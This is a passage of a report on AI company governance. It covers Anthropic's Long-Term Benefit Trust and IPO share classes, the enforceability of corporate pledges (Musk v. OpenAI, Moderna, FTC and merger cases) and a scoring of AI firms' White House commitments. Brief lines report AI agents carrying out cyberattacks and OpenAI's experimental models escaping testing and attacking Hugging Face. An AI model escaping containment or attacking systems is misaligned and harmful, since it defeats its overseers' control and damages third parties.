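In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter use this case to build a general argument about mission guardians, people with the power to put a company's mission ahead of its investors' wishes. They think guardians can do too much as well as too little. Critics usually expect too little, because founders, investors and employees with stock all press guardians to favor profit, and Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen. But investors can't remove guardians, and nobody can pay them according to results, since there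 is no agreed way to measure a benefit to humanity. Guardians might therefore cause what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", hurting investors and damaging their own mission as well.

Fried and Reiter count only three companies whose guardians can overrule investors to pursue a mission that conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors in the first two had no way to remove the guardians, and both companies had a public crisis. Anthropic had no such crisis, and a large enough majority of its stockholders could end the guardians' power. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and expect any company that appoints guardians in future to copy it.

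Three companies are too few to support much of a generalization, and the two failures are less alike than they look. Unilever's shareholders lost billions and its chief executive resigned, but the company had also angered investors early in 2022 with a failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. OpenAI's investors came close to disaster in November 2023, but those who kept their shares saw the company's valuation rise about tenfold by March 2026. And since the review of Sam Altman's dismissal blamed a breakdown in trust, the directors may not have been acting for the mission.

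Both cases also fit the explanation that the boards had enough power to start a fight but too little to win it. Unilever could defeat the Ben & Jerry's directors because it kept control of the business, and OpenAI's staff could defeat their board by threatening to join Microsoft. A kill switch would have spared investors some of the damage, but it wouldn't have helped either board achieve its aims. The Ben & Jerry's arrangement also lasted 21 years before its first public crisis, much longer than Facebook's user votes or OpenAI's profit cap.

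Fried and Reiter leave out companies such as Bosch and Patagonia, where a mission-driven owner has control and there are no outside investors. They also leave out companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose owners' missions depend on the business doing well. These exclusions make sense for a study of severe conflict, but they remove most of the arrangements that have worked. Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts studied. Fried and Reiter don't claim to know whether society would be better off without OpenAI's guardians, but they doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies can achieve much, because competitors without guardians will take any profitable business those companies refuse.

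### Anthropic's Trust as first designed

Anthropic wrote an early version of its Long-Term Benefit Trust into its first investment documents in 2021. The trust, in place by 2023, has five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of stock, Class T. Anthropic's outside lawyers, who drafted the arrangement, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trustees' power to elect directors would grow until they chose a majority of the board. Anthropic promised that this would happen within four years.

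Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and not interfere in ordinary business. They might, for instance, make sure the company's leaders had good reason to check new models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first. The company also had to notify the Trust before taking certain major steps. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and since then trustees have chosen their own successors.

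Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and made it possible to undo. Most changes would need the trustees' agreement, but a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without it. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained board seats, making the Trust hardest to remove when it had the most power. Anthropic didn't disclose the percentages. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had never shown the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

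Anthropic met its deadline in February 2026, less than three years after announcing the Trust, when it gave the trustees the right to elect four of its seven directors. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote. The trustees could have had a majority by filling the seat, but for at least five months the Trust had only three of the six sitting directors, and Amodei would have decided any even split.

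The same post partly answers the early critics, because it reports no provision in Anthropic's charter that let shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary stock also required the trustees' consent. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026. Three years after Anthropic announced the Trust, outsiders could see that the charter protected the Trust's seats, but they could not see how many votes it would take to abolish the Trust.

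### What changed when Anthropic went public

Before the listing, Dario Amodei owned about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. A normal share sale would have left him and the other six founders easy to outvote. Anthropic solved this with a single new share, Class F, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26. The share belongs to a company that the founders own together, and carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no right to profits. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

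After trading began on November 19, Zinner (2026) confirmed in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the final prospectus had kept the arrangement. Public investors bought Class A shares, which together have the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, but they hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters.

| Board seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now |
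|---|---|---|
| 2 | Common shareholders | Shareholders generally, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders |
| 1 | Investors with preferred stock | Shareholders generally, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders |
| 3 | The Trust | The Trust |
| 1 | The Trust | The Trust, subject to approval by the board's nominating committee |

The last row matters most because four votes make a majority. Ortutay reports that the Trust can neither appoint nor remove the seventh director without the nominating committee's consent, and that the founders will probably control the committee. Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls its board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Because of this exemption, a founder can legally help decide whom the Trust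 appoints.

If the committee refuses the Trust's candidate, or refuses to let the Trust remove the seventh director without cause, it can pass the decision to Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Employees other than the founders vote on a few such decisions through another special class of stock, Class E. The founders can therefore keep the Trust to three seats only if the staff agree with them.

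Zinner concludes that the Trust kept its majority, which is correct as long as the committee or the employees approve its choice for the fourth seat. The Trust can fill only three seats on its own. The LessWrong account of the charter as amended in September 2026 doesn't mention this condition, so it was probably new. Anthropic has narrowed its 2023 promise, but only slightly, because the founders can't put their own candidate in the fourth seat either.

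Outside investors lost more. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for investors to fill, so that the board would directly represent them "into the future". A general vote now fills that seat, and the founders can win every such vote on their own. The prospectus warns buyers that their votes will generally make no difference.

In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains two limits on the founders' majority. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share follows the public's votes in proportion. Their majority also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, KSL reports, so a hostile buyer would need more than one annual election to win control. The Class T share has no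 expiry date, so the Trust could become more powerful over time, but only after most of its designers have left.

### What the Trust can actually stop

The Trust can change who sits on the board, but it can't give the company orders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a new model too dangerous to release, they could advise against it and replace directors who ignored them. Gadinis doubts that they could always remove a majority, and the model might already be on sale by the time they did.

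OpenAI's nonprofit has more direct power over releases, since its safety committee can halt one. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who would make that decision at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, hadn't seen any explicit rule that it must go to the board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and in late October both of its members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, were directors chosen by the Trust. The Trust could influence safety decisions through them, but the committee would have to learn about a danger in time.

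Much depends on who the trustees are. Frazier calls choosing five people for such a job a gamble on their character. Of the original five, only the chair, the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still there in October 2026. Another, Paul Christiano, is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The other trustees in October 2026 were Ben Bernanke, who once led the Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one place vacant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Its members are well qualified to judge an economic or military emergency, but they would need help to judge whether a model's safety tests were sound.

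### A useful restraint or a way out?

Fried and Reiter see stockholders' power to abolish the Trust as a restraint on its trustees. Trustees who know that stockholders can dismiss them will hesitate to start a fight like the one at Ben & Jerry's, and investors may be more willing to fund a mission they can escape if it becomes ruinous. The power also lets stockholders correct mistakes in the Trust's design. Anthropic had no earlier example to copy, and a flawed trust that nobody could change might do harm for decades.

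AI Lab Watch saw the same power as a way to end the commitment. The Trust exists for moments when the mission would cost investors a great deal, which is when they would most want to get rid of the Trust. The power can matter even without a vote, because trustees who expect to be overruled may never object. Fried and Reiter accept this drawback, saying the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little.

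Both arguments assume that investors can override the Trust, which has become less certain since the listing. Mowshowitz, who read the October prospectus closely, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Outside shareholders couldn't win a general vote to do so, since they have at most 49.9% of the votes, and Amazon and Google have no general vote. Early critics feared that a few big investors would dissolve the Trust, but that now seems less likely than the founders and staff dissolving it during a dispute in which the trustees want to slow the company down.

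Founders and staff have a financial interest in the company. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $21 billion at the November 20 price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, which would still leave more than $4 billion. Many employees own stock too, as OpenAI's staff did when they forced Altman's return. But the founders designed the Trust when they didn't have to, and people who joined Anthropic because of its mission may defend that mission better than a pension fund would.

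Investors who can't vote can still put pressure on a company by refusing to buy its shares. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure hurt the price of its planned share sale, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change their 2025 agreement. Anthropic's listing suggests this pressure may be weaker than he expects, because the company received about $117 billion from investors and business partners who couldn't outvote the founders or the Trust.

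But Anthropic will need more. Zinner puts its commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. Its suppliers include Google and Broadcom, which also own its stock and have contracts that govern when it can borrow and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Nothing suggests that a supplier has used these rights to influence a decision about safety. Still, Anthropic has to keep selling to pay its bills, regardless of who elects its directors.

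### Companies owned by foundations

Northern Europe has much longer experience with companies that investors can't control. Foundations own Carlsberg, Novo Nordisk and many smaller Danish companies, or hold a majority of their votes. The foundation usually has to keep the company and spend the dividends it receives on research, culture or charity. Nobody owns the foundation, so its board has to follow the foundation's statutes and answer to a public supervisor.

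*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by the economist Steen Thomsen and several colleagues, found that Danish companies owned by foundations replaced their managers less often and borrowed less than other Danish companies. About 60% survived for 40 years, against about 10% of the others. Earlier studies had found foundation-owned companies roughly as profitable as those with ordinary owners, which surprised economists who expected managers without demanding shareholders to become lazy.

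Some of the difference in survival has little to do with how well the companies are run. Many businesses disappear because a competitor buys them, often at a good price, and a foundation prevents that if it has promised not to sell. Founders also tend to give a foundation a business that is already large and profitable, while the comparison group includes many that were never going to last. Thomsen's team could adjust for a company's size and industry but not for everything the founder knew about its prospects.

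Henry Hansmann and Thomsen avoided part of this problem by comparing foundations with each other. They studied 113 Danish companies owned by foundations between 2003 and 2008 and found that companies performed better the more separate the foundation's board was from the company's management. Anthropic's trustees are not on its board, which makes it closer to the Danish companies that did well than OpenAI is, since OpenAI's foundation and business have nearly the same board.

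These results concern profit and survival, but AI developers promise something else. The Novo Nordisk Foundation gives more to medical research when its company sells more medicine, so it seldom has to choose between the two. When the foundation used its power in 2025, it did so to improve the business. Novo Nordisk had fallen behind its American competitor Eli Lilly, and the chair and six other directors left after disagreeing with the foundation about how much of the board to replace. The Danish evidence therefore offers little guidance to a trustee who has to stop the sale of a profitable AI model.

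### Do the AI companies' structures make a difference?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, published Lévesque's comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Lévesque chose the three because their legal forms differ. Google belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation, OpenAI has moved from nonprofit to capped-profit company to public benefit corporation (PBC), and Anthropic combines a PBC with a trust. All three say that AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, but Lévesque finds that they put money first when it conflicts with their missions.

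Lévesque's explanation is the cost of building AI. Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2, which Lévesque cites, supports this by showing an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If every company has to keep raising money from investors to pay for computers, a special board changes who approves the fundraising but doesn't remove the need for it. DeepMind also fits this explanation, since it failed to win independence from the company that was paying its bills.

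The finding is too sweeping. Anthropic accepted a serious commercial risk when it resisted the US Defense Department in February 2026, and OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for a model to be delayed. Commercial interests didn't simply prevail in either conflict, though neither example shows that structure caused the restraint. OpenAI's history is also a poor test of legal form, because its need for capital grew enormously in the same years that it changed structure. The sharpest contrast is between Google's ordinary corporation and Anthropic's trust, but the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board only in February 2026 and had left one of its seats empty for much of the time since.

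## Can anyone enforce a broken pledge?

Officials can sometimes enforce a broken pledge, but the people who relied on it seldom can. Anthropic's trustees can replace directors without going to court. Most pledges have no such trustees, so someone has to sue, and the law limits who can. A business partner has to prove that the company made a definite promise and that trusting it caused a loss. The public that a charity serves usually can't sue. Shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting the public, but they often profit from the neglect. Regulators have wider powers, which they have used mostly in privacy and merger cases.

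### Contract and reliance

AMD could take Intel to arbitration because the two companies had signed a contract. A contract normally requires each side to give or promise something to the other. A public pledge usually doesn't meet this requirement, because the firm asks for nothing in return. Developers accept a contract when they sign up for a platform's API, but that contract typically lets the platform change the terms.

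American courts can also enforce a promise because someone relied on it, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The person suing has to show that the firm made a clear promise and should have expected people to act on it, that they reasonably did so, and that it would be unjust not to enforce the promise. Twitter's assurance in 2011 that a smart programmer could always build a great company on its platform would probably fail this test, because Twitter didn't specify what access it would provide or at what price. Reddit gave Christian Selig a more definite assurance in January 2023, when it told him by phone to expect no API changes that year. But he would have had to prove what Reddit said on the call and which subscriptions he sold because of it.

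Even a developer who wins in court may not receive enough money to deter the next breach. In the earlier example, a developer spends 100 on an app and loses 30 instead of making a profit of 20, because the platform takes 50 of its earnings. Damages for breach of contract aim to put the developer where it would have been had the platform kept its promise, so the platform would owe 50. Under promissory estoppel, a court may award only enough to undo the developer's loss of 30, and the platform would keep 20 of the 50 it took.

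It is hard to prove that an individual company relied on a pledge. Inventors who didn't know that a patent was in the Eco-Patent Commons, for example, could not claim that the pledge had influenced them. A manufacturer that did read a pledge may have chosen the technology for its price, and engineers rarely write down that a patent pledge decided their choice. But a pledge can also affect a manufacturer that never saw it. If enough other companies adopt a technology because of the pledge, the technology may become a standard that everyone has to use.

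Contreras wants courts to enforce only the pledges that other companies are likely to rely on. In a separate 2015 article, he proposed a way to do this, which he calls market reliance and takes from American securities law. An investor who sues over a company's false statement doesn't need to have read it, because courts can presume that the share price reflected the statement and that the investor relied on the price. Contreras would have courts presume that companies in a market relied on a public pledge, unless the firm that made it proves otherwise. A manufacturer facing a lawsuit over a pledged patent would no longer have to find an old memo showing why it chose the technology.

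The comparison with shares is imperfect because economists can measure how much a share price moves within minutes of an announcement, but they have no similar record of how an industry responds to a patent pledge. The presumption that the industry relied on the pledge would probably have been wrong for the Eco-Patent Commons, which had almost no measurable effect on citations. Market reliance is still only a proposal, and it would suit a pledge to chip makers or app developers much better than a promise to benefit humanity, which isn't addressed to any particular market.

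A promise is easier to enforce once a firm has repeated it to a judge. Contreras mentions that Monsanto, the seed company, publicly committed not to enforce its patents against farmers whose fields accidentally picked up traces of its modified genes. A group of organic farmers and seed sellers didn't trust the pledge and sued to have the patents declared invalid. Monsanto's lawyers repeated the pledge in court, and in 2013 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the company was now bound by it.

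### Moderna's vaccine patents

Moderna announced in October 2020 that it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against other vaccine makers "while the pandemic continues". In March 2022 it narrowed the pledge. It said it would never enforce the patents against companies making vaccines for 92 low- and middle-income countries, but that elsewhere vaccines were no longer scarce and it expected other companies to respect its rights. That August it sued Pfizer and BioNTech, makers of the main competing vaccine. Moderna asked for money only for the period after the March announcement and did not try to take their vaccine off the market.

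Pfizer and BioNTech argued in England that the pandemic, and therefore the pledge, had not ended in March 2022. The World Health Organization didn't lift its declaration of a global emergency until May 2023, so the dispute covered 14 months in which Pfizer's vaccine earned tens of billions of dollars. The English High Court ruled in July 2024 that the pledge gave the companies no defense for what they did after March 7, 2022. A German court in Düsseldorf found in March 2025 that they owed Moderna compensation.

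Moderna's pledge didn't say who would decide when the pandemic was over, so the company could end most of the pledge by announcing a change, while the World Health Organization still considered the pandemic an emergency. Moderna had a fair argument that a promise made during a shortage should not outlast the shortage, but the pledge mentioned the pandemic, not the supply of vaccines.

Pfizer and BioNTech would also have struggled to prove reliance. They began the final trial of their vaccine in July 2020, more than two months before Moderna made its pledge, so the pledge can't have persuaded them to develop the vaccine. A smaller company that built a factory in 2021 because of the pledge would have had a more sympathetic case.

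### Who can sue for a charity

The law usually leaves attorneys general to enforce a charity's promises, because the people it serves are too numerous and too hard to identify to do so themselves. If any of them could sue, the charity might spend its money on lawyers. Donors generally lose the right to enforce those promises once they have given the money, unless they reserved a right or gave it for a specific purpose. An attorney general can therefore accept terms that the charity's supporters dislike. For example, the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring instead of opposing it, and some supporters disliked the terms.

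Elon Musk tried to use the exception for gifts with a specific purpose. On August 5, 2024, he sued OpenAI, its president, Greg Brockman, and Sam Altman in federal court. He argued that the $38 million he had donated was given on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit working for humanity, and that this made the money a charitable trust. He said Altman and Brockman, with Microsoft's help, had breached the trust and unjustly enriched themselves by moving OpenAI's staff and technology into a business.

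The evidence for a condition on Musk's funding came partly from messages he and Altman exchanged in 2015. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years, and Musk answered that governance was critical because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit. The defendants replied that none of this was specific enough to create a trust, and that OpenAI had spent the money years ago. The Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Altman and OpenAI also denied ever promising that the organization would stay a nonprofit forever.

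Musk wanted Altman removed from OpenAI's board and damages paid to its charitable arm. His expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times the amount he gave. Wazzan had been testifying for an hour on May 18, 2026, when a clerk interrupted to say that the jury had reached a verdict on liability, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

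After three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI had argued that he had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, the Free Press Journal reported. He sued in August 2024, so those periods began in August 2021 and August 2022. OpenAI said Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the business in 2019. Musk said he had not known of any breach, or that the breach was not complete, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment around the start of 2023. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims.

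The verdict did not decide whether Musk's donations created a trust, whether anyone breached it, or whether Microsoft helped them do so. The jury also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had forfeited his claim by trying to hire its staff for a competing business. The trial did not test OpenAI's safety record because the judge repeatedly excluded evidence about it.

Both sides overstated the result in their own favor. Musk called it a "calendar technicality", but time limits have a purpose, and OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt argued that Musk had held back his claims so he could use them against a competitor. Savitt also said the jurors had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts" and that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit. The jurors' finding concerned only the timing of the lawsuit, so it can't support the second claim.

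Musk said he would appeal, and his lawyers were preparing to do so in late May (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). Separate competition claims against OpenAI were still waiting for a possible second phase of the trial. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested the appeal would be difficult. Appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact, such as the date when Musk should have known about the alleged breach.

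Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a firm narrows a pledge gradually. OpenAI changed its structure in several steps between 2019 and 2025. If a donor sues after the first step, a court may find that no harm has happened yet, but by the last step the deadline to sue may have passed. California's attorney general has more time, because state law generally allows ten years to sue over charitable assets.

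### When a broken promise counts as deception

The FTC, the US agency that sued Facebook over competition, also enforces a consumer protection law that doesn't require it to prove anyone relied on a promise. It can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company didn't intend to mislead them. It considers the overall impression a statement gives, so careful wording in a footnote may not protect the company. Only the FTC can sue under this law, but the states have similar laws, and some let consumers sue too.

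In 2011 Google settled FTC charges that it had used Gmail account information to start a social network, Google Buzz, after telling users it would use the information only for email. It paid no fine but agreed not to misrepresent its privacy practices again. The next year the FTC accused it of breaking that agreement by telling users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them for advertising, and then tracking them. Google had also said it followed an advertising industry code that required honesty about such practices. It paid $22.5 million to settle, without admitting wrongdoing.

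That was a record penalty at the time, but Google earned as much in about four hours. The FTC could impose it only because of the earlier settlement, since the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's main way of winning refunds for consumers in federal court. The agency can still obtain orders that hurt a company in other ways. That same year, it made the photo app Everalbum destroy the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos, after the app kept pictures it had promised to delete.

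A law firm's post, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (July 2023), argues that the same law covers AI companies' promises. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had just agreed to a list of safety commitments at the White House. The post acknowledges that many were vague, with words such as "developing" and "prioritizing", but argues that others were definite enough to check, including promises to test models for listed risks and to report publicly what the models could and couldn't do. Some companies also repeated the commitments on their own websites. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary agreement on moving Europeans' data to the United States.

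This argument is convincing for a company that says it tests its models when it doesn't. It is weaker for a company that meant its promise and later withdraws it openly, because consumers then know the promise no longer holds. The FTC has limited such changes for personal data. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' data and then applied a looser policy to information it already held. Gateway could have used the new policy for new customers. No comparable limit protects people who chose a product because they expected its maker to stay open or keep a nonprofit in charge.

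The promise also has to matter to consumers, so a consumer protection regulator is poorly placed to enforce promises made to the wider public. Someone choosing a chatbot for a child may well care whether the company tested it for dangerous advice. OpenAI's promise to help a competitor that is close to building AGI could matter far more to the world, but few people subscribe to ChatGPT because of it.

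The FTC began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The agency confirmed the investigation on September 30, after the companies disclosed the cyberattacks by their AI agents. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal document demands, each more than 50 pages long. Citing a person familiar with the matter, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and details of privacy policies, and that it planned to make top executives testify.

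The FTC uses these demands to help it decide whether to sue, not to accuse either company of breaking the law. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. A group of state attorneys general went further and sued OpenAI the same day, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

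### Promises made to win approval for a merger

A company that wants to buy another often needs a competition authority's approval. The authority can turn a promise into a legal duty, but only before it approves the deal. European law treats binding conditions, false statements and public assurances very differently.

| What the company gave | Example | What the European Commission can do about a breach or falsehood |
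|---|---|---|
| A binding condition | Google's commitments on Fitbit, 2020 | Fine it up to 10% of its yearly revenue and, in some cases, withdraw approval |
| A false statement during the review | Facebook's statements on WhatsApp, 2014 | Fine it up to 1% of its yearly revenue, and withdraw approval if it relied on the statement |
| A public assurance | Oracle's pledges on MySQL, 2009 | Usually nothing under merger law |

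Google accepted binding conditions when it bought Fitbit, a maker of health-tracking watches. It agreed not to use European users' Fitbit data for its search advertising for ten years. It also agreed to keep giving other apps free access to the data through an API when users consent. An independent trustee checks that it complies. Twitter's developers had no such protection, because no authority had to approve Twitter's decision to open its API.

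The European Commission let Facebook buy WhatsApp in 2014 without any condition about data. During the review, Facebook twice told the Commission that it couldn't reliably match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts automatically. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, which could then link the accounts. The Commission found that this had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information. Facebook said the errors were not intentional.

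The fine was less than 1% of the $19 billion price Facebook had announced for WhatsApp. It did not affect the merger, because the Commission had considered what would happen if Facebook combined the data and had approved the deal anyway. The Commission fined Facebook for misinforming it, not for breaking its word to users. Jan Koum, WhatsApp's co-founder, had told users in 2014 that nothing would change for them, but this public assurance was not part of the approval. In April that year, though, an FTC official warned both companies that breaking WhatsApp's privacy promises could count as deception.

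Oracle's pledges on MySQL came closer to being binding. Oracle, which sold expensive database software, agreed in 2009 to buy Sun Microsystems, the owner of the popular open-source database MySQL. The European Commission feared that Oracle would neglect MySQL because it was a cheaper competitor. On December 14, 2009, Oracle published ten pledges, most of them for five years. It promised to keep releasing improved versions of MySQL under the open-source GPL, to spend more on development each year than Sun had, and to set up a customer advisory board. The Commission welcomed the pledges and approved the purchase in January 2010, but it did not make them conditions of the approval.

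Oracle kept its most important pledge, to release MySQL under the GPL, and was still doing so long after the pledge expired in 2014. In 2011 it began selling some new features only in a paid, closed edition, which the pledges allowed as long as the free edition kept improving. The threat of legal action can't explain why Oracle continued the GPL releases after the pledge expired. Michael Widenius, one of MySQL's creators, had started a fork called MariaDB in 2009, so users who disliked Oracle's plans had an alternative.

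## How many of their public commitments have AI companies kept?

Nobody can say exactly how many public commitments AI companies have kept, because the companies publish too little about what they do. The most thorough count found public evidence that 16 companies had kept just over half of their promises to the White House. Most of those promises cost little to keep. Two other promises became expensive. OpenAI never gave the computing power it had announced to its team researching how to control very advanced AI, and Meta launched its leading model of April 2026 without releasing it openly.

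### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to check what they did afterward.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check compliance using only what the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company earned one point for each indicator its published material showed it had met, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%,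 and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the scores depend a good deal on interpretation.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made images and audio | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and can't do | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
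| Test models by attacking them ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

Anthropic's score for protecting model weights shows how the method works. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. Anthropic earned one point for describing security measures for its weights, such as requiring two people to approve certain actions, and another for mentioning a program against insider threats in its safety policy. It missed the third point because the policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that only staff who needed the weights could access them. Two points out of three gave it 67%. Across all eight commitments, Anthropic earned 24 points out of 30, or 80%. OpenAI came first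 with 25 points (83.3%), and Apple came last with four (13.3%).

Together the 16 companies earned 256 of the 480 points, or 53.3%. The preprint's summary rounds this to 53%, while the summary of Wang and colleagues' conference version gives 54%, although its text still gives 53.3%. The figures for model weights differ more. Both summaries give an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but the preprint's tables show 23% because they award all three points to Palantir, a data-analysis company that the text lists among the 11. The 17% figure is probably right, since according to the text no company earned full marks.

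The average also depends on how much weight each commitment gets. The commitment to public reporting has seven indicators and the one on rewards for outsiders has two, so reporting counts three and a half times as much. If all eight commitments count equally, the average falls to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google.

### Why the scores don't show who kept their word

A low score may mean only that a company didn't disclose what it had done. Public reporting was the only commitment that required companies to publish anything, and they had reasons not to say more than they had to. A detailed account of how a company protects its weights could help a thief, and the FTC can treat a false claim about safety as deception. Some zeros come from applying one list to very different businesses. Meta scored zero for protecting weights, but the commitment covered only proprietary and unreleased weights,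 and Meta gave away the weights of its main models.

Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the low scores on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because such a reward works only if people know about it. Eight companies showed no sign of offering one for their AI systems. Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce no point for its rewards program because the company did not say that the program covered AI.

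A high score can be just as misleading. Eight companies made no models that produce images or audio, so the researchers gave them full marks for labeling such content. Excluding those 32 automatic points, all 16 companies together earned 224 of the other 448 available, or half. Every company earned a point for describing what its models could do, which also serves as advertising, and another for joining a consortium run by a US government agency.

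Companies had also promised some things they were already doing. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would use outside testers. It earned all three points for red-teaming. None of the indicators measured how securely a company ran its tests, and OpenAI's test security failed in July 2026, when its experimental models escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

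The most revealing indicators cover actions that could lose a company money or control. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, for example by making the teams' assessments part of the process for launching a model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared nonpublic information with the government, by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Even companies that earned these points showed only that they had set up a procedure, not that it ever delayed a profitable release.

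### Why did the first companies to sign score higher?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. The two extra months can't explain much of the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Apple had only five months, which may partly explain its score.

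The companies' scores track membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, more closely than the date they signed. The forum's six members all signed in July 2023 and averaged 74.4%. The seventh early signer, Inflection, was not a member and scored 36.7%, below the September average. Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, so the company may have had few people left to write safety reports. Joining the forum could itself earn a company two points for sharing information, but these would add only 6.7 percentage points to its score, a small part of the 34-point gap between members and everyone else. The members include some of the richest AI developers, which could more easily afford to test their models and publish the results.

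### A warning from the chemical industry

The chemical industry tried a similar scheme on a larger scale. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public that viewed the industry favorably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main US trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. The code required members to work on reducing pollution but set no reduction targets. Members graded their own progress. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for ignoring the code.

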